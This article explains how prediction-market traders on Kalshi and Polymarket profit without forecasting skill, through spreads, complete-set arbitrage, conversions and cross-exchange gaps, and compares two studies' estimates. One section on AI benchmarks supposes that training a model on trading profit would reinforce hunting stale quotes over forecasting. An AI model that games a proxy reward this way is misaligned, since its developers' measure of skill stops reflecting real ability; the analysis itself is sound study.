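# Prediction-market profits that need no forecasting skill, and what they mean for profit as a training signal

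## How event contracts trade and when profit needs no forecast

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as elections or sports matches. The two best known are Kalshi, a US exchange regulated under federal derivatives law, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain. An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price can be read roughly as a probability. A price of 60 cents implies about a 60% chance.

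People often make money on such an exchange without being good at predicting. Some traders earn steady profits from the way the contracts and the exchange work, with no insight into the event that the rest of the market lacks. How much of all profit comes this way matters to anyone who treats profit as evidence of foresight, now including people who build AI systems.

Trading across prediction markets totaled $123.6 billion in October 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together, according to a count by the investment firm a16z crypto cited in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, put Kalshi's third-quarter volume at about $142 billion, including about $68 billion in parlays, contracts that pay only if several events all happen. Institutions traded $26.3 billion on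 Kalshi in October, up from $622.7 million in April, excluding market makers, according to Chernikova (2026) in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*.

These totals overstate the money staked, because exchanges usually count a contract at the $1 it could pay rather than the price the buyer paid. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on a Saturday in September, when Kalshi's volume reached a record $3.01 billion, long-shot parlays made up 38% of volume on just $4.1 million of stakes, or well under half a cent per dollar of parlay volume. Sports and parlays accounted for about 85% of Kalshi's face-value volume in the month before November 20, while finance and economics together accounted for less than 1%. The 2026 midterm elections drew $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket combined, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections, according to *How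 the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026).

### Contracts, order books and fees

Each question has two contracts. YES pays $1 if the event happens, and NO pays $1 if it does not. At settlement, the exchange declares the outcome and holders of the winning contract collect. Occasionally, a Polymarket question settles with the dollar split between the two sides. Traders can also sell before settlement. In an example from Polymarket's documentation, a trader buys YES at $0.40 and sells after the price rises to $0.70, making 30 cents per contract. The trader keeps that profit even if the event does not happen.

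Traders on both exchanges post offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks), so neither exchange needs to set prices itself. Each exchange lists the standing offers in an order book. A trader who posts an offer and waits is a maker, and one who accepts a standing offer immediately is a taker. The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, and takers pay it to trade without waiting.

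Traders can't see this gap from the single probability on the screen. In Polymarket's example, a YES contract has a best bid of $0.34 and a best ask of $0.40. The site displays the midpoint, 37%, but someone buying immediately pays $0.40 and someone selling immediately gets $0.34. If the spread is wider than $0.10, the site shows the last traded price instead, which may no longer be available. A large buy order fills at the cheapest asks first and then at higher ones, so a quoted price applies only to the quantity available at that price.

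Then there are fees. Polymarket charges takers only, by a formula in Polymarket's fee rules:

fee = number of contracts × rate × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the price. As of late 2026, the rate is 0.05 for sports, elections, finance and parlays, 0.01 for most other subjects, and zero for geopolitics. At the 0.05 rate, the fee on 100 contracts is $1.25 at 50 cents each, a stake of $50, but only 5 cents at 99 cents each, a stake of $99. Fees are therefore close to zero for trades near certainty and much higher for toss-ups, and this difference determines whether several of the strategies that need no forecast are profitable.

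### Splitting and merging a dollar

Exactly one of YES and NO will normally pay $1, so a pair is worth $1 whatever happens. On Polymarket, anyone can split $1 of collateral into one YES and one NO, or merge a pair back into $1 at any time before settlement.

An exchange can create new contracts by matching a buyer of YES with a buyer of NO. Suppose a market has just opened and no one owns a contract yet. If one person bids $0.60 for YES and another bids $0.40 for NO, the bids add up to $1, so the exchange takes the dollar and gives the first buyer a YES contract and the second a NO contract. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) also describes the reverse case, in which the exchange matches a seller of YES with a seller of NO, merges their contracts and pays them both. Buying YES at price *p* is equivalent to selling NO at 1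 − *p*.

Polymarket argues that the prices of YES and NO should sum to $1 because anyone can split and merge, and so can profit whenever the prices don't. If traders are bidding $0.62 for YES and $0.41 for NO, another trader can split $1 into one of each, sell both for $1.03 and keep 3 cents before fees. If the two are on sale for $0.97 together, a trader can buy both and merge them into $1. This is arbitrage, which means buying and selling claims with linked payoffs so that the profit is fixed whatever the outcome, provided every part of the trade goes through.

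### One forecast scored two ways

Trading profit is what a trader receives from sales, settlement and payments by the exchange, minus what the trader spends on contracts and fees. A trader who buys *n* YES contracts at price *a* and holds them until settlement makes *n*(*x* − *a*) minus the fee, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Forecasters have a different yardstick. The Brier score of a probability forecast *p* is (*p* − *x*)², the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Its useful property is that lying does not help. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the score is (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, and the average of the two simplifies to

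(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster cannot affect the second term. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they actually believe. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives this proof and presents a benchmark that scores AI agents on their probabilities for Polymarket questions, without having them trade.

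In their worked case, an agent forecasts 80%, the market price implies 60%, and the event happens. The agent scores 0.04 and the market price scores 0.16. If the agent also buys 100 YES contracts when the best bid is $0.58 and the best ask is $0.62, it pays $62 at the ask plus a fee of $1.18 at the 0.05 rate.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
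| Agent's Brier score (forecast 0.80) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Market's Brier score (price 0.60) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Agent's profit on 100 contracts | +$36.82 | −$63.18 | +$16.82 |

So far, profit and the Brier score both indicate that the agent knows something, but they stop agreeing when the details change. With 1,000 contracts at the same price, the profit is ten times larger and the Brier score is the same. An agent that put the chance at 65% would also have bought, since the expected payout of $65 exceeds the cost of $63.18, and would have made the same $36.82 from a much worse forecast. An agent that put the chance at 61% would not have traded. Given a true chance of 80%, its forecast is slightly better than the market's, but the improvement is too small to cover the spread.

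Now take a maker who has no opinion. This trader posts a bid for 100 YES contracts at $0.58 and an ask for 100 at $0.62, and two impatient strangers accept them, one after the other. The maker has earned $4, pays no fee, and owns nothing when the event is decided. There is no forecast here for a Brier score to grade. (There is risk, though. If news breaks between the two trades, better-informed traders will take whichever offer is now too generous and leave the other one standing. Makers call that loss adverse selection.)

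Neither measure is informative about a single event. Even with the Brier score, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that reliably detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over the market price takes about 350 settled questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

### A test for profit without forecasting

One way to separate the two sources of profit is to ask whether a strategy would still make money on average if the trader's estimate of the event always matched what public information already implies. If it would, it is a non-forecasting strategy.

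If public information pointed to 60%, the agent that estimated 80% fails the test, because with its estimate set to 60%, the purchase at $0.62 loses $3.18 on average. The maker with two offers passes because its trade didn't depend on having a better estimate than anyone else.

The benchmark is public information, which can differ from the market price, and some of the easiest profits on these exchanges come from that difference. When a team scores, everyone watching knows that its chances have improved, but an offer to sell YES at the old price may remain open for a few more seconds. Such an offer is called a stale quote. If the new score implies an 85% chance, a trader who buys at $0.60 gains about 24 cents per contract on average after the fee, while having the same view of the match as every other viewer.

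Strategies that pass the test still need something, and it is convenient to sort them by what that is.

Some profits that need no forecast rely on a payoff identity, a rule that ties the payoffs of several contracts together. If exactly one of three candidates must win, a complete set, meaning one YES contract on each of them, pays exactly $1. If the contracts sell at $0.30, $0.35 and $0.31, a hundred complete sets cost $96 and pay $100, and the buyer need not know anything about the candidates. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the fees, which come to $3.26 at the 0.05 rate and leave a profit of 74 cents. At the 0.01 rate, the profit is $3.35. Gebele and colleagues list other payoff identities. For example, if exactly one of *n* outcomes must occur, a set of one NO contract on each pays *n* − 1 dollars.

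Taking stale quotes requires speed, and little else. The trader has to see the public fact and reach the exchange before the maker cancels.

Other strategies profit from patience and capital. A contract on an event that is almost settled may sell for 97 cents because its owner wants cash now. The buyer of a hundred contracts ties up $97.15, including the fee, and makes $2.85 when the exchange pays out, provided the event really was settled. The spread a market maker earns is also payment for waiting.

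People who bet for fun tend to overpay for longshots, so a trader can also profit by selling to them, without studying any particular event. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College who studies prediction markets, told Chernikova that institutions on these exchanges fall into three groups: those that make markets and mostly try to keep their books balanced, those that quote prices on parlays and take the other side, and those that trade against small traders' biases, such as overpaying for longshots. This grouping is one expert's impression rather than a measurement, but it notably has no separate group for institutions that are simply better at predicting events.

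Finally, the exchange itself may pay traders. Polymarket gives part of its taker fees to busy makers. Under the standard terms in its documentation, these rebates begin at $200,000 of weighted volume over 30 days, and a maker in the fourth tier receives $15 for every $100 of fees their trades generate. Polymarket also pays a holding reward, currently 4% a year, on the value of positions in eligible markets. Under the rule as written, someone who split $1,000 into YES and NO shares and held both for a year would earn about $40 at that rate, whichever side won.

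It is sometimes hard to say whether a profit required forecasting. A market maker who has no opinion about an election must move both offers when a poll comes out, and moving them by the right amount takes some judgment. Quoting a parlay means estimating how likely several events are to happen together. What public information implies is obvious after a goal but far from obvious after six conflicting polls, where working it out is most of what forecasters do. Such cases have to be judged individually, on the details of the trade.

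### Profit as a test and a reward for AI

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now trade on these exchanges as a test of their ability. In Prediction Arena, a 2026 benchmark, six of them traded with real money. A model cannot have memorised the answers, because the events have not happened yet, and the event's outcome determines the result without a human grader whom the model might learn to please. These features also make profit a candidate reward for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many actions, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score would be the money the model makes or loses.

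But a dollar from a stale quote raises that score as much as a dollar from a better forecast. If profits from stale quotes are easier to find, training will mostly reinforce the search for them. There is some reason to expect this, since machines already do well at this kind of trading. In *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, Chepkova (2026) reported that 14 of the 20 most profitable Polymarket accounts looked like bots, and attributed the edge of automated trading mainly to speed and arbitrage.

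Nechepurenko and Shuvalov make a related objection, arguing that profit mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk, so an agent betting heavily on near-certain events can show a profit with no predictive edge. They would score the probabilities instead, which removes that problem. But an agent that copies the market's 60% gets the market's Brier score without having found out anything, so their benchmark also reports the difference between the agent's score and the market's. Profit also depends partly on whether an agent can tell which of its disagreements with the market are large enough to be worth the spread and the fee, and a good Brier score does not show that it can.

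## Complete-set arbitrage on Polymarket: 40 million dollars or 0.3 million

Complete sets are the simplest case of profit without a forecast, because they pay the same whoever wins. Researchers can look for these trades directly because Polymarket settles on a public blockchain. Two groups studied the same twelve months. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated the profit at $39.6 million, and Gebele and colleagues at $291,424. Most of the difference comes from what each group counted as arbitrage, and much of the larger figure seems to be money that traders earned while prices could still move against them.

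### What a full set must pay

Take an event with *n* possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. Write Y_1 for what a YES contract on outcome 1 pays, N_1 for what the NO contract pays, and so on. One YES contract pays $1 and the others pay nothing, so

Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_n = 1

Each NO contract pays $1 minus whatever its YES contract pays. Adding this up over all *n* outcomes gives *n* dollars minus the single dollar that goes to YES:

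N_1 + N_2 + … + N_n = *n* − 1

If YES contracts on the three candidates in an election sell for $0.42, $0.33 and $0.21, a complete set costs $0.96, which is 4 cents less than its $1 payout. The taker fee, at the 0.05 rate, takes a little over 3 of those 4 cents.

Fees are higher for events with many outcomes. At the 0.05 rate, the fee on a set is about 2.5 cents for two evenly matched outcomes and about 4.5 cents for ten. A taker therefore profits from buying all ten contracts only if they sell for less than about 95.5 cents in total.

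A NO set is worth buying in the opposite situation, when the best bids for YES add up to more than $1. If those bids are $0.46, $0.36 and $0.23, which total $1.05, then NO contracts are on sale for $1 minus each bid, or $0.54, $0.64 and $0.77. Together, the three NO contracts cost $1.95 and pay $2.

A complete set still pays $1 when a question is settled badly, as long as exactly one outcome settles as YES. Saguillo and colleagues mention the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, which ended with two declared winners, Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi, although Polymarket's rules allowed only one of them to settle as YES. That presumably cost somebody money, but the holder of a complete set would still have collected $1.

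Holding every outcome can be difficult. Polymarket's documentation page *Negative Risk Markets* explains that some events open with named outcomes, unnamed placeholders and an outcome called "Other". When a new candidate enters the race, a placeholder takes that candidate's name and "Other" no longer covers that candidate. Polymarket advises people to trade only the named outcomes. Anyone who follows that advice holds an incomplete set, and loses the whole stake if the winner is someone not yet named.

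### Converting NO contracts into cash

A trader who buys 100 of the NO sets above and waits for settlement has $195 tied up, plus fees, for a gain of at most $5. Polymarket lets traders skip the wait in many events with several exclusive outcomes. The trader hands in NO contracts and immediately receives cash and YES contracts on the remaining outcomes. With three outcomes, the rule is

N_A + N_B = 1 + Y_C

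It is easy to check by going through the possible winners.

| Winner | NO on A pays | NO on B pays | Both NO contracts pay | $1 plus YES on C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| C | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

At the prices above, a trader buys 100 NO contracts on A for $54 and 100 on B for $64, then converts them into $100 in cash and 100 YES contracts on C. The trader sells the YES contracts at the $0.23 bid for another $23. The trader has spent $118 and received $123, all within seconds if the orders fill. Fees at the 0.05 rate come to $3.28, which leaves a profit of $1.72.

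Buying all three NO contracts and waiting six months for settlement would have earned the same $1.72, but on $198.28 of capital, a return of 0.9%. The trader who converts can reuse the money a minute later.

The converter is a program on the blockchain. In this example, it creates a new pair of YES and NO contracts on C and gives the trader the YES. It takes the NO out of circulation, along with the two NO contracts the trader handed in. The three NO contracts would have paid $2 at settlement. Of that, $1 backs the new pair and the other $1 goes to the trader.

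The same reasoning works for any number of outcomes. One NO contract on each of *k* outcomes is worth *k* − 1 dollars plus one YES contract on each remaining outcome. If *k* is 1, the trader gets no cash, and the NO contract converts into one YES contract on every other outcome, which is the case Polymarket describes in its documentation. A full set of NO contracts converts entirely into cash.

The version of the converter that Gebele and colleagues studied did not work in reverse, so someone who bought a complete set of YES contracts for $0.96 had to wait until settlement to collect the dollar. Gebele and colleagues wrote a prototype of the reverse conversion and found that it needed only slightly more computation than the existing one. It also needs an extra safeguard, because a NO contract on a placeholder that can never win is certain to pay a dollar, and a careless design would issue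 such contracts without money to back them. Polymarket may have since added a reverse conversion. Dune, a company that publishes blockchain data, lists "horizontal" merges for multi-outcome events among the actions available on Polymarket's newer contracts, and the name suggests turning a full set of YES contracts back into cash.

When a trader's contracts on mutually exclusive outcomes cannot all lose, Kalshi instead frees capital by returning the cash it no longer needs to hold. The trader may then face limits on selling those contracts.

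### How the count reached $39.6 million

Saguillo and colleagues examined about 86 million filled orders in markets that settled between April 1, 2024 and April 1, 2025. For each account, they dropped orders under $2 and treated orders filled within 950 blocks (batches of blockchain transactions) of one another as parts of a single trade. They say 950 blocks take about an hour, but at the rate Gebele and colleagues use, roughly one block every two seconds, it is closer to half an hour. Saguillo and colleagues then calculated how many sets the account had assembled in that time and subtracted the cost from the payout.

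| Type of trade | Profit |
|---|---|
| Buying YES and NO on one contract for less than $1 together | $5.90 million |
| Selling YES and NO on one contract for more than $1 together | $4.68 million |
| Buying YES across the outcomes of one event | $11.09 million |
| Buying NO across the outcomes of one event | $17.31 million |
| Selling YES or NO across the outcomes of one event | $0.62 million |
| Trading logically linked markets | $0.10 million |

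These lines add up to about $39.7 million, slightly more than the total in the paper.

The last line covers pairs of markets whose outcomes constrain one another. Traders might bet on who will win Georgia in one market and on the margin of victory in the other. If the contracts on every possible Democratic winning margin cost $0.52 in total, and a contract in the first market that pays if the Democrats don't win costs $0.45, a trader can buy them all for $0.97, and exactly one will pay.

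To find such pairs, Saguillo and colleagues used a DeepSeek language model to check 46,360 pairs of markets tied to the 2024 US election. It flagged 1,576 pairs as dependent. An automatic check cut those to 374, and the researchers kept 13 after reading them by hand. Many of the model's mistakes came from confusing different election results, such as the popular vote and the electoral college. Traders had made $95,157 from the linked pairs, about 0.2% of the total.

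That figure is probably a considerable undercount. The search covered only markets on the same topic with the same end date, and kept only pairs in which one group of outcomes exactly matched another. It left out looser links, such as the one between winning a semifinal and winning the final.

Saguillo and colleagues also estimated how much arbitrage was available, whether or not anyone took it, but their method seems to overstate the amount. They used the prices of completed trades instead of standing offers, carried each price forward for up to two and a half hours, and set it to zero if the contract had not traded by then. In a quiet market, this could make a YES and NO pair look very cheap just because nobody had bought NO in the past few hours. By this method, 7,051 of the 17,218 contracts had at least one opportunity, with a typical profit of around 60 cents on the dollar. Yet traders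 took only about 1% of what the method found in US election contracts. They are unlikely to have passed up the other 99%, so most of it was probably never available.

### Why the stricter count is so much smaller

Gebele and colleagues counted a profit only where they could see how the trader had locked it in. For conversions, the trader had to acquire all the NO contracts within about ten seconds before converting them. For sets held until settlement, the trader had to assemble a contract on every outcome within ten minutes. Their total for the same twelve months was $291,424, less than a hundredth of the $40 million figure. Over their whole sample, which includes 259 million trades on events listed up to the end of 2025, they found $1.12 million.

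They left out pairs of YES and NO on the same contract, which make up $10.6 million of the larger total. Polymarket keeps one order book for each question and displays it from two sides. A bid of $0.58 for YES appears on the other side as an offer to sell NO at $0.42. If the lowest ask for YES is $0.62, a trader who immediately buys both YES and NO pays $1.04. In general, the pair costs $1 plus the spread, so it never costs less than $1. To check this, they recorded Polymarket's live data for a week in May 2026 and rebuilt both sides from 308 million messages. The two sides were exact mirror images, apart from 20 isolated errors in the data feed.

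But traders did end up with pairs that had cost them less than a dollar. One way is to buy the two sides at different times. A trader buys YES at $0.50, the price of YES rises, and twenty minutes later the trader buys NO at $0.42. The pair cost $0.92, so an 8-cent profit is now guaranteed, but if the price of YES had fallen instead, the trader would have lost money. Market makers also acquire such pairs. One who bids $0.58 for YES and $0.38 for NO, and has both bids filled, owns a pair that cost $0.96 and earns the 4-cent spread.

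Counting only the profitable pairs makes this worse. Suppose a trader with no skill buys YES at $0.50 and later buys NO at either $0.45 or $0.55, with equal probability. The pair costs either $0.95 or $1.05, so the trader breaks even on average. A count of pairs bought for less than a dollar includes the 5-cent gains but omits the 5-cent losses. The longer the window, the further prices can drift, and the more false profit the count will include. Gebele and colleagues also count only the profitable sets among those held to settlement, but their window is shorter and the amounts are tiny.

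Saguillo and colleagues also counted profits from incomplete sets. Many events include candidates with almost no chance, and a trader can save trouble by skipping them. They added the estimated cost of the missing contracts to the price of the set. Suppose a trader buys YES on three of four candidates for $0.95, and the fourth last traded at $0.02. The study would count a profit of 3 cents, although the trader loses 95 cents if the fourth candidate wins. Three cents is a fair estimate of the average profit only if the fourth candidate's chance is about 2%. If it is 5%, the average profit is zero.

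The strict count leaves out some real profit. A trader who takes a minute to collect NO contracts through standing offers and then converts them has locked in a profit, but much of it falls outside the ten-second limit. Part of the $1.12 million is also not cash, because traders often kept some of the YES contracts they received from the converter. Gebele and colleagues valued these at the estimated ask, which is more than the traders could have sold them for at the time. Conversions of full NO sets, which leave no YES contracts to value, account for only $205,531 of the $1.09 million from conversions.

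### How much of the money was at risk

Comparing the two studies gives a rough estimate of how much of the $39.6 million was safe profit, a split that neither study reports. The comparison is most direct for YES sets, because traders could not convert them and both studies looked for traders who bought YES on every outcome. Saguillo and colleagues found $11.1 million in profit from these sets. Gebele and colleagues, covering a longer period, found 4,014 profitable sets worth $14,199 in total. This suggests that almost all of the $11.1 million came from sets that could have lost money, because they took more than ten minutes to complete or left an outcome uncovered.

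The $10.6 million from pairs on a single contract must have carried risk too, since a trader could not normally buy both sides at once for less than $1. These two categories alone account for $21.7 million, or 55% of the total.

The $17.3 million from NO sets is harder to judge. Real conversions fall in this category, and a limit slightly longer than ten seconds would include more of them, though nobody has published how many. If NO sets resemble YES sets, nearly all of the $39.6 million was at risk at some point.

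The size of the individual profits suggests the same. The most successful account in the larger study made $2.01 million over 4,049 transactions, an average of about $500 each. Another made $768,566 over 211 transactions, an average of over $3,600. Until July 2024, the median profit on a conversion was about $1. The average for the best accounts will always exceed the median for everyone, but this gap is very wide for trades that are supposed to be of the same kind.

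Some of the biggest gains may not come from ordinary trading. One account bought YES and NO on the same contract for less than 2 cents each and made $58,983 on the trade, which Saguillo and colleagues attribute to mispricing. Gebele and colleagues describe a similar case from December 2025, in which three addresses made $381,748 from 75 conversions in seven minutes, while prices just before and after stayed close to 50 cents. The researchers suspected that related accounts were passing money to one another, so they excluded these trades, which would have raised their total by a third.

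The risky part of the $39.6 million did not necessarily come from skill at forecasting. A market maker who collects a cheap pair earns the spread without any view about the event. Someone who bought YES before good news and NO after it may have predicted the news or been lucky. The records used for the larger estimate do not separate these cases, so the estimate can't be used to measure profit from forecasting or profit made without it.

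### Which gaps stay open

Completed trades show only the price gaps that someone traded on. To find the rest, Gebele and colleagues rebuilt full order books for sampled hours between April 14 and May 19, 2026. After each change, they calculated whether a taker could have profited after fees by buying on one side of a payoff identity and selling on the other.

They found 2,098 episodes in which YES contracts were too cheap compared with NO, and only 36 of the reverse. The converter would explain this. Traders can convert cheap NO contracts and have their money back within minutes, but to profit from cheap YES contracts they have to hold a set until settlement. Until late 2022, Polymarket had no converter and set prices by a formula instead of an order book. In a sample from those years, the two kinds of gap were about equally common. That is consistent with the converter explanation, though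 too much else changed in between for the comparison to prove it.

How long the gaps lasted is less certain. The paper analyzes durations for 624 episodes but does not explain how these relate to the 2,134 counted above. Of the 624, 366 were open at both the beginning and the end of the sampled hour, so the paper treats them as having lasted at least 50 minutes. Among the others, the median was 16 seconds for cheap YES contracts and 8 seconds for cheap NO contracts, but the NO figure is based on only five episodes, too few to draw much of a conclusion.

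A visible gap can last for an hour because the profit isn't worth waiting for. If a complete set costs $0.99 including fees and the event is a year away, the buyer earns about 1% a year.

### More competition, smaller profits

The typical profit from gaps that traders can convert at once has fallen. Up to July 2024, most conversions made money, and the median profit was about $1. In late 2024 and 2025, the median fell to about 20 cents and losses became more common. By early 2026, the median was about 8 cents. Gebele and colleagues interpret this as a sign of growing competition, but they add that changes in the kinds of events on offer and in order-book depth could also have contributed.

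The top ten addresses earned 75% of the profit from conversions. In the larger count by Saguillo and colleagues, the top ten earned about 21%. This gap would make sense if the larger count included many ordinary traders who happened to buy both sides of a question within half an hour.

In most conversions, the trader is now a maker on at least one of the contracts. These conversions are more often profitable, but those in which the trader is only a taker earn more on average. A maker can end up with only some of the contracts, so even on a trade with a fixed payoff, much of the profit now goes to people who accept some of that risk.

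The fee changes of November 2026 have a similar effect, because Polymarket still charges makers no trading fee. Someone who takes every contract from standing offers in a market with a 0.05 fee rate often needs a gap of about 3 cents to break even.

### Seconds and a few dollars in basketball

*Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) is the most detailed study of standing offers. It is based on 75 million order-book snapshots for 173 NBA games played in February and early March 2026, when Polymarket charged no fees on these markets.

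Gebele and colleagues searched 3,042 markets for episodes in which both sides of a single market together cost less than $1, and found 37. Of these, 30 came after the game had ended, when market makers had withdrawn and the remaining offers were probably not usable. The other seven lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. A trader putting up to $100 into each would have made $210 in total, mostly from one lopsided game in which makers had stopped quoting. Even these seven may not be real, since the researchers warn that small errors in Polymarket's data feed can produce the same pattern.

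Cheng and colleagues found more arbitrage when they compared two related markets on the same game. For example, one contract pays $1 if the favourite wins, and another pays $1 if the underdog wins or loses by only one point. At least one must pay, so buying both for less than $1 in total is safe once both orders have filled. If the favourite wins by exactly one point, both contracts pay and the trader collects $2.

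There were 290 such episodes. Nearly all occurred during play, and most in the last minutes of the game, when a single basket can move one price before the other adjusts. The median episode lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of 1.01%. In 77% of them, the trader could not have spent the full $100, because only about 15 pairs were available at the quoted prices. The double payout never happened, and the total profit, with the same $100 limit, was $560 for a month of games, or a little over $3 per game.

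The snapshots were 3.6 to 5.5 seconds apart, so this search missed any episode that began and ended between them. A quicker trader might have found more episodes, though Cheng and colleagues give no reason to think those would have offered more contracts. Gebele and colleagues did not count these trades because the link between the two markets comes from the rules of basketball, and Polymarket has no way to convert one into the other.

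A pair of contracts bought for $0.99 gains 1 cent before fees. At Polymarket's current rate for sports, the fee is larger than that gain unless one contract costs about $0.88 or more. Some games reach such prices near the end, so a taker could still make some of these trades, for a fraction of a cent per pair.

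## The same question on two exchanges

Kalshi and Polymarket list many of the same questions, often at different prices. If YES on one exchange and NO on the other together cost less than $1, a trader can buy both and collect $1 whether or not the event happens, provided both exchanges settle the question the same way. The exchanges don't share an order book, so price gaps between them can stay open for months.

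### Buying one side on each exchange

Suppose an election question settles in three months. YES costs $0.60 on Polymarket. On Kalshi, the best bid for YES is $0.64, so NO costs $0.36. Buying one of each costs $0.96.

The trader deposits money at both exchanges beforehand, then buys 1,000 YES contracts on Polymarket and 1,000 NO contracts on Kalshi as close to the same time as possible. If the price on the second exchange moves before the order there fills, the trader is left with an ordinary bet.

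Kalshi uses the same fee formula as Polymarket, but with a rate of 0.07, and rounds the result up to the next cent, according to Allium's *Kalshi Fees*. Some Kalshi products have their own schedules. Kalshi listed no settlement fee when it filed this formula with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. At Polymarket's 0.05 rate for elections, the trade looks like this:

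| | Polymarket: 1,000 YES at $0.60 | Kalshi: 1,000 NO at $0.36 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $600.00 | $360.00 | $960.00 |
| Taker fee | $12.00 | $16.13 | $28.13 |
| Capital tied up | $612.00 | $376.13 | $988.13 |
| Payout if the event happens | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Payout if it does not | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The profit is $11.87, or 1.2% in three months. That is 4.9% a year if the trader can keep repeating it. Fees have taken $28 of the original $40.

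The profit depends heavily on the question's subject. At the same prices, the trade would earn $21.47, or 9.1% a year, on an economics question, where Polymarket's rate is 0.01. It would earn $23.87 on a geopolitics question, where Polymarket charges nothing. Before the changes of November 20, 2026, Polymarket charged 0.04 on politics and 0.05 on economics, so the new rates make this trade slightly less profitable for elections and much more profitable for economics.

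Interest also matters when returns are this small. Kalshi pays a variable 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, subject to a minimum balance. The Kalshi half of the trade would earn about $3 in interest over the three months, bringing the total profit to about $15 if the Polymarket half earns no holding reward. Leaving the whole $988 at Kalshi as cash would earn about $8.50 without any trading.

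The trader could sell both contracts early, once the prices converge, but as a taker they would pay a second set of fees, which would probably exceed the $11.87. After settlement, all the money is on one exchange, so the trader has to move some of it to the other before repeating the trade. The exchanges also pay in different currencies. Polymarket uses USDC, a cryptocurrency that trades one-to-one for dollars, while Kalshi uses ordinary dollars (CoinDesk, 2024).

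### Matching 100,000 questions

These pairs are hard to find because exchanges share no identifier for events, and each writes its own titles and rules. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) provides the first large set of matches, covering 102,275 events on ten platforms from 2018 to August 2025. It excludes sports, which together with parlays now make up most of Kalshi's volume.

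Comparing every question with every other would have meant checking about 10 billion pairs, so the researchers considered only pairs on different platforms, in the same subject category and with overlapping dates. An OpenAI model then converted each question and its rules into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For each question, the researchers kept the 20 candidates with the closest lists. Language models then compared the question's rules with those of each candidate, first quickly to remove obvious mismatches, then more slowly to decide whether the two questions would settle the same way. The whole process used about 200 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

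To check the results, a human annotator labelled 1,000 pairs from this last stage. The agreement score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By the researchers' measure, fewer than 2% of the pairs the models rejected or accepted at this stage were false matches.

About 6% of events had a counterpart on another platform. Gebele and Matthes found 1,501 groups of equivalent questions and 1,645 groups in which a YES on one question guarantees a YES on another. For example, if J.D. Vance wins the 2028 presidential election, a Republican has won, so buying YES on "a Republican wins" and NO on "Vance wins" pays at least $1, and $2 if another Republican wins.

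Matches were concentrated in prominent questions that stayed open for weeks, while the median question lasted about a day. Roughly 8% of Polymarket's questions had an equivalent elsewhere, compared with 2% of Kalshi's, because Kalshi listed a much wider range of questions.

### Gaps of 2 to 4 percent

Gebele and Matthes could reconstruct prices and costs for seven of the ten platforms. After deducting fees and a typical spread, they found that prices for even the most heavily traded combinations were usually 2–4% away from the level at which the arbitrage would disappear, or roughly 2 to 4 cents per dollar of payout.

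Many of the gaps also lasted a long time. In one large group of equivalent pairs, a profitable trade was available for nearly the whole time both questions were open, usually because one platform's price was consistently higher. In another group, there was almost never a profitable trade, because fees on platforms such as Futuur, which the study put at 6%, were larger than the price difference.

Trading fees were lower in the period these figures cover. The study assumed no fee on Polymarket's order book and a flat 1.5% on Kalshi. Today, trading an election pair with both prices near 50 cents costs 3 cents in fees, at least 1.5 cents more than the study deducted. A gap that the study measured as 2 cents after fees would now be worth very little.

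The researchers also simulated a trader who, starting in 2022, always entered the equivalent pair with the highest annualised return and held it until settlement. This trader made 1,219% in 800 days from 15 trades, or about 19% per trade, so the result depends on a few very large gaps rather than the usual 2–4%. The price data for order-book exchanges were midpoints with an assumed spread, and they didn't include how many contracts a trader could have bought. The simulation is therefore better evidence that large gaps appeared than that anyone could have earned this return on a large sum.

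The largest market in the study, on the 2024 US presidential election, also had price gaps. Traders exchanged $3.3 billion on Polymarket and over $1 billion on Kalshi, and neither exchange charged a trading fee. Before the first major network called the result, the gap between the two exchanges averaged about 3 cents after costs and at times stayed as high as 7 cents.

### No way to cancel the two positions

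Gebele and Matthes argue that traders left a 3-cent gap open in such a busy market mainly because closing it would have tied up their capital. Someone who holds YES and NO on the same Polymarket question can merge them into $1 and use the money again. A YES on Polymarket and a NO on Kalshi may also add up to $1, but neither exchange will pay it out early, because each holds collateral only for its own contracts. Kalshi has no claim on the collateral at Polymarket and no way to verify that the contract there has the same payoff.

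Even when two blockchain platforms list the same question, their contracts can't cancel each other. In a widely used design, a contract's identifier depends on who reports the outcome and on the platform's own question number, so the two platforms issue different contracts.

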